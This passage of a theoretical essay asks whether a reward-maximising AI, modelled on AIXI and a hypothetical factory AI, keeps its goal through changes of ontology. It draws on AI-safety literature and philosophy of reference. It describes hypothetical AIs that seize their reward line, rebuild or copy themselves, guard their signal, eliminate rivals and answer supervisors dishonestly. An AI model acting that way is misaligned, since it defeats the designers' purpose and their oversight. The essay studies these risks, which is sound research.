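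Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison between AIXI and a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating her. Even if she completely revised her theory of how the game works, she could still read her score in the corner of the screen.

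New instruments don't have to cause a problem either. If the factory AI builds an infrared camera, it can send the pictures through its existing image channel, just as people look at infrared photographs with ordinary eyes. The list of possible percepts stays the same, and the AI learns what the new patterns mean the way it learned everything else.

Other goals defined over percepts have the same protection. In *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth argues that reward-seeking is not fundamental to AIXI, because the theory also works with a wide class of other utility functions. For example, an AIXI whose goal was to see a particular sequence of images would still have a well-defined goal after revising its physics, just as a reward-seeking AIXI would.

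### What the immunity argument holds fixed

De Blanc's exemption for goals defined as reward assumes that the agent's possible inputs stay fixed. He discusses replaced sensors and unequal time steps as unsolved problems for goals about the world, but they also threaten this exemption. New physics doesn't change the set of possible percepts, but rebuilding the agent could. De Blanc doesn't draw this conclusion, which is inferred from two separate remarks in his paper. The wider case against reward's immunity also combines sources that discuss other questions.

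A superintelligence that has short-circuited its reward is especially likely to rebuild itself. To keep its score at 1 for as long as possible, it has to replace worn parts, and it has no reason to choose new ones as slow and fragile as the originals.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines the reward at each step as a function r(o) of the observation o that the environment sends. If the agent's receiver can distinguish 256 observations, r is a table with 256 entries. A new receiver that distinguishes 65,536 will deliver 65,280 observations that aren't in the table. The agent could avoid this by converting every observation to the old format, as with the infrared camera. But then the agent or its designers must already have decided that the format is the part of the receiver worth keeping.

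Reward is also harder to specify for an agent that plans in terms of physics. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* notes that some events are simple to describe from the agent's own point of view but complex to describe physically. For AIXI, "my reward is 1" is a single symbol. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano imagines a physical version of AIXI in a box with one wire in and one wire out. He supposes that, even with a complete description of the universe, it would take another 10,000 bits to specify which events are the signals on those wires.

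AIXI can treat such a specification as part of a hypothesis about what it will receive next. If the specification is wrong, later percepts will usually show the error. An agent whose goal is written in physical terms can't wait for that, because it can't evaluate a plan until the specification settles which events in its model count as reward. The definition of "my total future reward" therefore has to specify what the signal is, how much reward each signal contains, how often to count it, whose signal matters and what happens when it stops.

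### Input channel or stored number?

Nate Soares's post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* is about AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Soares imagines AIXItl running on a robot that can win a game only by rewriting its own code. AIXItl can't win, because it chooses only what goes into its output register and has no control over the program that does the choosing.

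In the comments, an objector described an AIXI that has already learned physics and sees itself in a mirror. The objector argued that it could work out how light produces the signals from its camera, then hack its input registers to get the maximum reward. The objector had originally written "reward register", and Soares replied that AIXI has no such register. It doesn't save its rewards anywhere and acts only to maximise the signal on its input channel. He agreed that it would use electromagnetic radiation to flip bits on that channel. The objector had already changed the wording by then, so they agreed about what AIXI would take control of.

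They still disagreed about how much AIXI could learn about the rest of the machine. Soares said AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory matched its calculations, but would not believe that changing the memory could change the calculations, so it "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code. The objector answered that some of AIXI's hypotheses simulate a robot that acts almost exactly as AIXI does, and that evidence would shift weight towards those hypotheses. Another commenter replied that even these hypotheses keep AIXI's choices outside the simulated world.

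For AIXI, then, reward is whatever arrives, but the builders of a physical machine still have to specify where the reward counts as having arrived. Suppose the factory AI's score comes down the line, a chip copies it into a memory cell, and a program adds the cell's contents to a running total. If the AI holds the line at 1, all three numbers are as high as the AI could make them by doing its job. But an AI whose goal is a high number in the cell could ignore the line and write to the cell directly, and one whose goal is a high running total could replace the total with an enormous number in a single step.

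Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is also part of its environment, and that the environment can change it. Numbers inside the machine are therefore part of the world, as numbers on the line are, and the line, the cell and the total differ only in their position in a chain of physical events. As in Cohen's and Meinke's examples, the AI could face this choice without discovering any new physics.

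### Larger numbers and faster steps

AIXI's set of rewards is fixed in advance, so "the highest reward" has a single meaning. A machine that can rebuild its receiver isn't limited to a fixed set. Suppose the factory's line carries the score as an 8-bit number, with 255 as a perfect score. A 16-bit line could carry 65,535. If reward means the fraction of the full scale, the new line is no better than the old one. If it means the number itself, the maximum reward is 257 times as large, and each further bit roughly doubles it.

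An agent whose goal is the reward number itself never reaches a saturated state, because it could always extend the register. It might never even start collecting. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that is rewarded only once, the first time it takes a certain action, and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward, so no policy is best. An agent that could double its maximum reward at every step before collecting would have a similar reason to wait, even with a discount of 0.1 per cent a step.

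The length of a step raises a different problem. A commenter on Soares's post observed that AIXItl measures time in cycles of input and output, and any amount of real time may pass between cycles. The factory AI received one score a minute. If it rebuilds the line to deliver a score every tenth of a second, it gets 600 scores a minute, but how much it gains depends heavily on whether its discount applies to steps or to minutes.

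Suppose the discount factor is 0.999 per step, however long a step lasts. A line held at 1 forever is then worth 1,000 at any speed, but a faster line leaves less time for an accident between scores. If the chance of losing the line is 0.001 per minute, it is about 0.0000017 per tenth of a second. Shortening the step from a minute to a tenth of a second therefore raises the line's value from about 500 to about 998, the same gain as making the slow line 600 times safer.

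The faster AI is also much less patient in the outside world's time, since a reward loses half its weight after 69 seconds instead of eleven and a half hours. A saturated agent could therefore lose most of its reason to keep investigating, which step 3 requires, just by improving its hardware.

### Copies and successors

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai gives AIXI as an example of an agent that is selfish because its utility depends on its own perceptions. A comment on the post considers such an agent just before it is copied. One of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Suppose the original has an even chance of becoming either copy. It can then expect 0.5 units if the chooser is selfish and 1 unit if the chooser is generous, so it wants the chooser to be generous. But the chooser, once it exists, gains nothing from the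 other copy's pleasure and takes the 1 unit. The original therefore has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

Another commenter compares the way an agent refers to itself to a file offset, a number that marks how far into a computer's storage some data begins. The number still locates the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but it locates something else on a computer with different files. Likewise, after the factory AI copies itself to ten machines, each with its own score line, "my reward" refers to a different line on each machine. The AI's earlier plan to keep "my reward" at 1 doesn't specify whether one of these lines matters or all ten.

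Replacing worn parts raises a milder version of the same problem. If the AI moves its program to a new machine and switches off the old one, it will probably count the new machine's line as its own. It is harder to say what it should count if the old machine keeps running for a week, or if the successor has been redesigned and keeps only the original's purpose.

New physics could raise the question of copies without any rebuilding. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly branches, and many branches contain a version of the agent. Some of Dai's commenters discussed whether AIXI should maximise revenue "in this timeline" or across all its copies in the multiverse. One replied that AIXI has no concept of its copies and can't find itself in the universe, since it is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds. That argument doesn't apply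 to an embedded agent, which could weight each branch by its quantum probability and behave much as before, or count every branch equally and behave very differently.

### Three ways to run one reward line

Suppose the factory AI has one reserve of energy left and can use it in one of three ways. Each keeps the score at 1 until the energy runs out. Option A runs one machine at 1 step a second for 100 seconds. Option B runs one machine at 10 steps a second for 50 seconds. Option C runs ten copies at 1 step a second for 20 seconds.

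| Option | Steps along one line of experience | Seconds on one machine | Seconds summed over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 200 |

Counting steps favours B, counting seconds on one machine favours A, and adding up the seconds on all the copies favours C. An AI that cared about its average reward per step would be indifferent, since the average is 1 in every case.

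While the AI ran on one machine at one step a second, the three counts always gave the same total, so it could not have learned from its rewards which count its designers had in mind. The totals differ only when the AI is able to change its own speed or copy itself, and it can do both without replacing any concept in its physics.

A defender of immunity can fairly reply that AIXI's formula adds up percepts along one sequence, so an AI that literally applied it would choose B without uncertainty. Relativity wouldn't change this, because it makes the number of seconds depend on the clock but doesn't affect the number of steps. The example therefore shows that an AI needs a rule as specific as AIXI's for its goal to survive the change, not that every reward goal is ambiguous. A trained system that has only learned to associate high scores with success may not have such a rule.

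The formula may also have consequences its designers never considered. If they wrote it when every step took a second, they may not have meant to build an AI that would give up half its remaining time for a faster clock. Like AIXI-atomic, the AI would keep a definite goal and still disappoint its designers.

### What an ending is worth

Even AIXI's formula leaves open how to interpret a history that stops. Some of the programs AIXI considers produce percepts for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter describe two interpretations. The usual one is that the agent dies and receives no further reward. They consider it just as natural to treat what comes next as unknown, and they explore a pessimistic rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

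In their example, action 1 is safe and always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Choosing action 1 every time is worth 1. If an ending is death, choosing action 2 every time is worth

2 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/16 + 2 × 1/64 + … = 2/3,

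because the weight and the chance of still receiving rewards both halve at every step. The agent should therefore play safe.

The pessimistic rule replaces each missing reward with the lowest reward on the list. That is 1 in this example, so an agent that has "died" is treated as if it kept earning 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes action 2 worth more than 2/3. Its exact value is 4/3, so the agent should now take the risk. They also mention a third approach, which ignores programs that have stopped and relies on those that still make predictions. An agent that ignored the chance of an ending would value action 2 at 2.

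Subtracting 1 from every reward looks like a harmless change of scale, but it affects the first rule differently from the others:

| Treatment of an ending | Rewards of 1 and 2: safe | Rewards of 1 and 2: risky | Rewards of 0 and 1: safe | Rewards of 0 and 1: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst rewards assumed | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
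| Endings ignored | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

(Wyeth and Hutter give the first two values in the top row. The other values follow from their definitions.)

The death rule and the pessimistic rule agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, as Wyeth and Hutter prove in general. The factory AI's scores run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't matter which of the two its designers pick. But suppose they had used scores from −1 to 0, with 0 for perfect work. Once the AI held its line at 0, it would receive the same reward as a dead agent. Under the death rule, it would have no reason to protect the line, and before seizing it, the AI would have preferred being switched off to doing honest work at −0.3 a minute. Under the pessimistic rule, it would expect −1 a minute after an ending, so it would guard the line carefully.

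AIXI's designers make these choices before they switch it on, and new physics doesn't call them into question. A physical agent also has to decide what counts as an ending. Suppose the factory AI could shut down for a century, survive a period of danger and restart from a backup. If it counts steps, the shutdown takes no time, because the next percept comes immediately after the last one. If it counts minutes with a 1 on the line, it loses about 52.6 million of them.

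### Can an agent take the shortcut without finding itself in the world?

AIXI can short-circuit its reward signal even if, as defenders of immunity might argue, it is outside the world and needs no physical description of its reward. It needs only a program that correctly predicts a score of 1 after certain outputs, and that program doesn't have to label anything "my reward line". Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner finds the delusion box this way, and the browser-based agent came to rewrite its sensors the same way. Step 2 therefore doesn't require an embedded ontology.

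Keeping the reward signal is harder. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier between AIXI's reasoning and its hypothetical worlds, which only incoming and outgoing bits can cross. An agent behind this barrier can learn that cutting its input wire would lower its score, and can protect the wire. But it can't represent its reasoning as taking place in a particular processor, so it may leave the processor unprotected or take it apart for materials.

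Christiano thinks the trouble could start earlier. His boxed agent has two models that predict its inputs equally well. In the first, its choices determine what happens on the output wire. In the second, the laws of physics do, and its choices have no effect. The second model is about 10,000 bits shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the choices enter the world, so it gets almost all the weight. Since choices have no effect in that model, they all have the same value. Christiano expects the agent to behave erratically, because its decision then depends on strange models with very little weight, such as one in which a particular string of 19 digits earns a large reward.

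Commenters disputed this. One argued that for each model that predicts a reward for a certain string, an equally simple model predicts a penalty, so their effects should cancel. Christiano had considered an exact cancellation and thought it extremely unlikely. Another commenter objected that AIXI's mathematics doesn't count actions toward a model's complexity as it does percepts, and that an AIXI with full control of its actions would ignore the possibility that the environment is computing them.

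The first of Wyeth and Hutter's two papers tests the most direct way of putting AIXI inside the world. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. They place it in a minimal version of the short-circuited score line, where it outputs a 0 or a 1 at each step and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. No computer program could generate that sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would produce it. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also removes the problem in deterministic environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes joint AIXI as an illustration of what can go wrong with embedding, and notes that its inventors did not intend it as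 a good solution.

They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which uses a special kind of oracle so that its hypotheses can include machines as powerful as itself. Such an agent can represent itself in its world and still maximise a sum of percepts, so embedding alone doesn't remove the protection that de Blanc describes. The protection also requires a fixed input channel, which some models of embedded agents lack. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence, but it may be the closest to the situation of a superintelligence that can rebuild every part of itself.

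### Which reward goals are vulnerable

AIXI as Hutter defined it escapes the problem, because its percepts, rewards and time steps are part of its definition and no experience can change them. A physical agent nearly escapes it too if it applies an explicit rule to a receiver it never alters, runs at a constant speed and makes no copies. New physics would change its predictions about the receiver, but everyday things like wires and voltages have so far survived scientific revolutions.

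Reward goals are vulnerable when an agent understands its reward as a physical process or a learned concept and can alter that process. The agent in the seven-step argument is particularly vulnerable because it has to protect its signal for as long as its investigations last. That gives it reasons to replace the receiver, make backups and speed up its hardware. If steps 2 and 3 succeed, they therefore make step 5 more likely, though in a different way from the one the argument describes.

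In most of the cases above, the agent causes the trouble by changing itself in ways that today's physics can describe. New physics contributes when it first makes such a change possible, or when it reveals an existing distinction, as with quantum branches and relativistic clocks. For a reward goal, step 5 should therefore be that a term becomes ambiguous when a discovery or an upgrade separates things that had always occurred together. The agent must then choose one reading before it can compare options such as A, B and C. Whether that choice gives it a new goal is a further question.

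## Would the goal itself change, or only its description?

When the factory AI picks one reading of "my total future reward", it may be replacing its goal or only finding a more exact way to state the goal it already had. According to step 7, it replaces the goal. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about the same question for words such as "mass" and "water", and their theories have different consequences for "reward".

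### "Planet", "water" and "mass"

In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun was a planet and the earth was not, and Copernicus reversed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* uses this case to illustrate an idea that Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made famous in 1962. They called theories on either side of a scientific revolution incommensurable, a term from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn explains incommensurability as a failure of translation, in which no single language can express everything in both theories.

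Kuhn traces the failure to the fact that scientists learn their basic words in groups, together with the laws of a theory. One physics student might learn what "mass" means from Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and then find by observation that masses attract each other. Another might learn it from the law of gravity and then find the second law by experiment. The two students agree about everything as long as the world behaves as Newton expected. But if the moon's orbit departs from the predictions, the first student can consider changing the law of gravity but not the second law, which is part of what she means by "mass". The second student can do only the reverse. If physicists have to change both laws at once, as they did when they adopted Einstein's theory, "mass" no longer means what it meant to either student.

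The factory AI could also have learned "reward" in different ways. One version might have learned that reward is whatever arrives on the score line, and later noticed that each arrival raises a running total. Another might have learned that reward is a rise in the total, and later noticed that arrivals on the line cause it. Both would do the same work for years. If an upgrade then separated the line from the total, the first would guard the line and the second the total. If a new physics replaced the concepts of signals, totals and minutes, the AI could not state its old goal in the new language. On Kuhn's view, whatever it pursued next would be a new goal.

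Kuhn thinks historians can learn the old language and become bilingual, although they still can't translate everything. The AI could likewise remember exactly what it used to want but be unable to express it in the terms it now uses for planning. Like someone translating a poem, it would have to decide which features of the original matter most, and there would be no uniquely right answer.

Philosophers disagree about how deep this problem goes. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, takes Kuhn and Feyerabend to mean that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable, and his later work limited incommensurability to small groups of connected terms. Most of the AI's vocabulary could therefore keep its meaning through a revolution,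 and "wire" probably would.

Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke defended a causal theory of reference, on which a word can keep referring to the same thing even if people change nearly all their beliefs about that thing. Speakers attach a word like "water" to some samples, and from then on it refers to anything of the same kind. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) attacks the traditional doctrine that the meaning of a term is a concept. He concludes that "water" referred to H₂O in 1750 just as it did in 1950, although no one in 1750 knew that water was H₂O. Kripke suggests that gold's yellow colour could turn out to be an optical illusion, and "gold" would still refer to the same substance.

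For the factory AI, the samples are the scores from its first years of work, and "reward" refers to whatever kind of thing those scores were. If signals turn out to be patterns in a quantum field, then rewards were such patterns all along, and only the description of the goal changes. But each score was a voltage on a wire, a number in a memory cell and a verdict on a minute's work, so it belonged to several kinds at once. If "reward" refers to verdicts, the 1s that the AI writes for itself are not rewards, just as fool's gold is not gold, and the AI made a mistake when it seized the line. The causal theory guarantees a constant goal only once something has settled which kind the samples represent.

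Kuhn objects similarly about water. H₂O includes ice and steam, but chemists in 1750 regarded liquidity as essential to water, and they did not accept until after the 1780s that one substance could be solid, liquid or gas. The word "water" therefore referred to liquid H₂O, which takes two properties to define, and if two are needed, it is unclear why there shouldn't be three or four. An agent ordered in 1750 to store as much water as possible could later fill the reservoir with ice if it followed Putnam, but would leave the ice out if it followed Kuhn.

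Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) offers a third view. Relativity has two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. A body's proper mass m is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass is

m/√(1 − v²/c²),

which grows with its speed v (c is the speed of light). Newton held that a body's mass is the same for every observer and also that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. Proper mass fits only the first claim and relativistic mass only the second. Field concludes, in the summary given by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), that Newtonians did not determinately refer to either quantity but "partially" referred to both.

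An agent told to give a space probe as much mass as possible could load it with lead, which would increase both its proper mass and its relativistic mass. It could also accelerate the probe to 87 per cent of the speed of light, which would double the relativistic mass but leave the proper mass unchanged. Adding lead clearly counts towards the goal, but the instruction doesn't specify whether accelerating the probe does.

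"Reward" fits this pattern if, for example, the AI has never had to distinguish steps from seconds. Choosing one makes its goal more definite without contradicting it. This imprecision may rarely matter. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. Similarly, whether reward is a voltage or the number it encodes makes no difference until the AI can get one without the other.

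The AI has a new goal if Kuhn is right, the same goal if Putnam and Kripke are right, and a more precise version of the same goal if Field is right. None of these theories predicts what the AI will do while the matter is unsettled.

### Why the old goal can't choose its own translation

We can express Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals as a calculation. Let U be the agent's present utility function. For each utility function V that its future self might have, the agent estimates how much U it can expect if that future self maximises V. It then picks the V with the highest estimate, which is normally U itself.

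Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal to make its promises credible, or because others have preferences about its goals. It might also drop part of its utility function if storing that part takes too many resources given how likely it is to matter. This last exception could make an ontological crisis worse. A factory AI that had only run on one machine at one speed would have had little reason to store a rule for comparing steps with seconds, so it might have discarded a rule it later needed.

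In a footnote to the same passage, Bostrom adds that an agent that changes its ontology might also change its goal representation, to translate the old one into the new ontology. Such an agent changes how its goal is expressed in order to keep its content the same, as physicists can do for the thermostat's goal.

The calculation breaks down when the old goal leaves several translations open. To compare future selves, the agent needs the value of U in outcomes that its new ontology describes, and it can't get that value without a translation map. Whichever map it uses will favour a future self that uses the same map. In the earlier example, the AI could spend its last energy on one machine at normal speed (option A), on one machine at ten times the speed for half as long (B), or on ten copies for a fifth as long (C). If it judges by steps, it should become an agent that counts steps, because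 that agent would choose B and get 500 of them. If it judges by seconds summed over copies, it should become an agent that sums over copies, because that agent would choose C and get 200. An agent can want very much to preserve its goal and still have no way to tell which successor would preserve it. (Bostrom's footnote does not discuss this circle, which follows from applying his argument to a goal with several translations.)

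The AI must decide how to scale the readings before it can average them, because 500 steps and 200 seconds have no common unit. Giving each reading a probability of one third, as it would with uncertain theories, does not determine the scale.

| Method of averaging the three readings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the totals as they stand | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| Scale each reading so that its best option is worth 1 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
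| Scale each reading so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The AI should choose B under the first two methods and A under the third. The old goal doesn't determine the scaling, so averaging replaces one unsupported choice with another.

A more cautious AI could act only where all readings agree. It would keep repairing the line, putting out fires and gathering energy, which would cover much of what a saturated agent does. But it would still have to use its energy for something, and it would have no reason to prefer any of the three options. Staying with A out of habit would add as much to the old goal as switching to B.

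Bostrom also suggests that software agents, which can copy themselves and swap memories, may be easier to tell apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. For such an agent, survival would then largely mean keeping the same goal. An AI that accepted this and faced three candidate goals would not know which of its possible successors was itself.

### Can an agent reason its way to a goal?

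The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that agents can work out what an underspecified goal requires. He starts with an AI that has to maximise paperclips, a goal that doesn't determine whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. Its designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI must learn what its final goal is. Petersen then sets out an argument, which he calls Hume's dilemma, that it can't learn this. If the AI revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason was already its real final goal. If it has no reason, the revision is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing.

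Petersen thinks the standard can be coherence. The AI looks for the beliefs and goals that fit together best, and it can revise any of them. Coherence is substantial enough to guide the AI but, in his view, too formal to be a goal itself. For instance, an AI that believes phlebotinum doesn't exist can't coherently aim to make paperclips out of it. By the same reasoning, an agent that stopped believing in caloric would have to stop trying to store it.

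Petersen finds this hopeful because he thinks it could lead an AI to reason ethically. He argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, and that for software there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He sees no sharp line between past selves and designers either, so the AI should see its designers as earlier links in its own chain of purposes. It would ask why they wanted paperclips and make useful ones. It would also consider the purposes of the people who had shaped its designers, and then everyone else's, until its reasoning resembled ethics. Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically become ethical.

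Petersen also comes closer than Bostrom to stating the seven-step argument. His reasoning covers complex goals, and he grants that a simple one, such as a plain reward signal, might not need to be learned. But he lists several ways a seemingly simple goal might turn out to be complex. One is that a superintelligence that had short-circuited itself to keep its reward at the maximum could still undergo a change in its basic ontology, "thereby complicating its goal content". He takes the phrase about ontology from Bostrom's passage on oracles. He gives the idea one sentence, which begins with "maybe", and doesn't argue for it. He treats it as a reason for hope, because an AI that has to work out a complicated goal might reason its way to ethics.

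However, a saturated agent would have little to reason with. Someone who wants to be happy can test her ideas of what that involves against her friendships, work and principles. A pure reward maximiser has a single aim, and options A, B and C are all consistent with everything it believes. It would also have to choose among several definitions of coherence, since philosophers haven't agreed on one. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Learning why the designers built the score line would not make the AI adopt their purpose either, because when it seized the line, it already knew that they wanted ball bearings.

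*Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge*, a 2014 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes an AI programmed to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It promotes kindness and church attendance until it understands human beings well enough to conclude that souls don't exist. Tegmark warns that any goal based on our present understanding of the world might turn out to be undefined in the same way. To be coherent, this AI would have to give up its goal, but being coherent wouldn't determine a new one. It might go on promoting kindness, which had only been a means, or it might stop acting altogether. The factory AI has an easier problem because its score line still exists, and it only has to decide what about the line matters.

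The mathematician Olle Häggström discussed Tegmark's challenge in a 2019 paper on the theory of AI motivation that Bostrom developed from Stephen Omohundro's work. He treated it as a reason to be less confident in the theory's predictions, not as a refutation. That judgement is fair for goal preservation in particular. An agent in crisis still has a motive to keep its goal, so the theory can predict that it will resist tampering by outsiders, but not which reading of the goal it will defend.

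### Does radical inquiry require changeable values?

Gillis (2016) argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that people survive changes in their picture of the world because they don't have one fixed utility function. Someone uses different parts of her mind when fetching coffee in the morning than on an evening walk, and each part deals with a new idea in its own way. Some of her aims still make sense after the change and others don't, and the results gradually merge. People also keep imagined versions of other people's viewpoints in mind, which gives them more to fall back on. The drawback of this flexibility is that their values drift.

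Gillis infers that an AI capable of pioneering science would also have to be open to value drift. In his view, an AI rigid enough to stay devoted to paperclips could not do the radical inquiry needed to understand people or exploit an unexpected discovery, so people would probably notice it and destroy it in time. He admits that this offers little reassurance, because an AI that has drifted away from paperclips may have adopted a goal that is equally dangerous and much stranger.

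The inference holds only if no other design can get through an ontological crisis, and Gillis states that premise as a conditional. AIXI is a counterexample in theory, because its goal stays the same whatever physics it comes to believe in. A physical agent might also need to be flexible only briefly. It could resolve the crisis once by choosing an interpretation of its goal, then protect that interpretation as firmly as it had protected the old goal.

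Selection might favour changeable values even if inquiry doesn't strictly require them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, accepts that a very intelligent agent could in principle have almost any goal, but doubts that a narrow one would last. An AI devoted to paperclips has to keep translating between fundamental physics and the human concept of a paperclip. According to the post, this takes effort that a rival could spend on becoming more capable, so agents that value intelligence for its own sake should win in the long run. The post also cites Jessica Taylor's view that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which intelligence doesn't affect.

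The argument from competition is weakest in the case where it matters most, that of a saturated agent, because such an agent may already have eliminated its rivals to secure its signal. The post calls this possibility the real crux, and replies that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. That gives the ruler a good reason to stay intelligent, but it is less clear why it would come to value intelligence more than the score line, when it can use intelligence to protect the line.

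### Lost faith and quantum mechanics

Readers of the post disagreed about whether people's goals change when their ontology does. One pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in an all-powerful, perfectly good creator can certainly change someone's goals, and expected discoveries about personal identity to matter more than discoveries about solid objects. The first reader responded by describing how strange quantum mechanics is, to show that the students' ontology had changed enormously with little effect on what they wanted.

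They also disagreed about what causes goals to change. The second reader held that greater intelligence brings more changes of ontology and that some of these change an agent's goals. The first thought the students were evidence against the idea that a change of ontology can change goals. If superintelligent agents turned out to have different goals, greater intelligence might have changed their ontology and their goals separately.

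Neither reader had data, and the LessWrong entry on ontological crises, which also uses loss of faith as its example, cites no study. Losing faith often means losing a community, a weekly routine and a source of authority, any of which could change a person's goals without any change in ontology. The students' desires for food, sex and company don't depend on any theory of matter, so their case is weak evidence about an agent whose only goal is defined in terms of such a theory.

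Still, the two cases suggest that the size of a revolution matters less than whether the goal is about something that the revolution removes or divides. The believer wants to please God, whom the revolution removes, but the student wants to paint well, and there are as many paintings in a quantum world as in a classical one. The factory AI resembles the student if its goal is a 1 on a particular wire. If its goal is about its own future experience, a discovery about copies or personal identity could affect it much as the loss of God affects the believer.

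Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of change that such anecdotes tend to blur. People often revise their beliefs about what they want, because they never knew precisely, but sometimes they change the goals themselves. His example of the second is someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. A former believer who still gives to the poor may have kept the goal and lost only one reason for it. To tell whether she has, an observer would have to look at what she now chooses.

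### Comparing choices before and after

The same approach could work for an AI. Call a translation of its old goal admissible if it fits the way the AI applied that goal before the revolution. The old goal settles a comparison between two options if every admissible translation ranks them the same way, and leaves it open if the translations disagree. The content of the goal has changed if the AI now ranks two options differently in a case that the old goal settled. If all the differences lie in cases that the old goal left open, the AI has only completed it. (This test is a proposal that extends Field's idea of partial reference from words to choices. Field did not apply it to goals.)

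Suppose the factory AI finds option D, a better power supply that would let one machine run at normal speed for 150 seconds instead of 100. D beats option A whether the AI counts steps, seconds on one machine or seconds summed over copies, so the old goal already ranks D above A. An AI that comes to count steps will rank the options B, D, A, C. It still prefers D to A, so it has completed its goal. An AI that comes to care only about its average reward per step has changed its goal, because it will be indifferent between D and A, which both average 1.

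New facts can change how an agent ranks options without changing its goal. A gold collector who throws out a box of fool's gold after a chemistry lesson still wants gold. The test should therefore compare only options whose relevant facts the agent already knew. The options also need descriptions that make sense in both ontologies, which is easiest if they are real arrangements of machines that the tester can point to. The agent also has to answer honestly, which a reward maximiser under supervision might not do.

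Even with these precautions, the test can conflict with the causal theory. The agent from 1750 knew what ice was when it refused to count ice as water. If it starts to fill the reservoir with ice after the chemical revolution, then according to the test its goal has changed, while Putnam could say that it has found out what water is. The test is more useful to the owner of the reservoir, who wanted something to drink and needs to know what the agent will do.

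Tegmark's AI fails the test unless it stops preferring anything. Once it knows that there are no souls, it knows that no option will send any to heaven. The old goal therefore ranks all options equally, and any preference the AI still has comes from a different goal. The first claim in step 7 is correct for goals like this one, whose central term refers to nothing.

It is much weaker for reward. An AI passes the test whether it counts steps, seconds on one machine or seconds summed over copies, so its goal has become more definite but has not changed. The second claim in step 7, that designers can't rely on the goal they fixed, still holds. The old goal settles the choice between D and A, but none of the other five pairs among options A, B, C and D. The designers could watch the AI on a single machine for years and learn nothing about how it would choose in those five. An AI that sums over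 copies has a reason to fill the world with machines like itself, while one that counts steps has a reason to build one machine and make it as fast as physics allows.

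## Can a goal be specified so that it survives a change of ontology?

Designers have to choose between two risks. If they define the factory AI's goal by its score, the goal usually survives a new physics but gives the AI a reason to seize the line. If they define it by sound bearings, the AI has no such reason but must find bearings in every new model of the world it adopts. Adding the two goals together doesn't help, because an AI that gets half its utility from each still gains by seizing the line and still has to work out what a bearing is.

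Most human goals resemble the goal about bearings. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, they are about latent variables in people's models of the world, which the models use to explain observations but which aren't observed themselves. For example, a parent wants a child to be happy, and happiness isn't a pixel in an image or a particle in a list. Designers would like to give an AI a goal about such a variable in the AI's own model, which they have never seen.

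### Matching a description to a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed specifying such a goal in two stages. The agent first learns a model of its environment, guided by a temporary utility function that rewards learning. It then switches to a permanent utility function that refers to objects in the learned model. The designers can't know in advance what the model will look like, so they provide descriptions of these objects, and the agent searches the model for whatever fits them. A description could consist of text, photographs, sounds, tables or equations.

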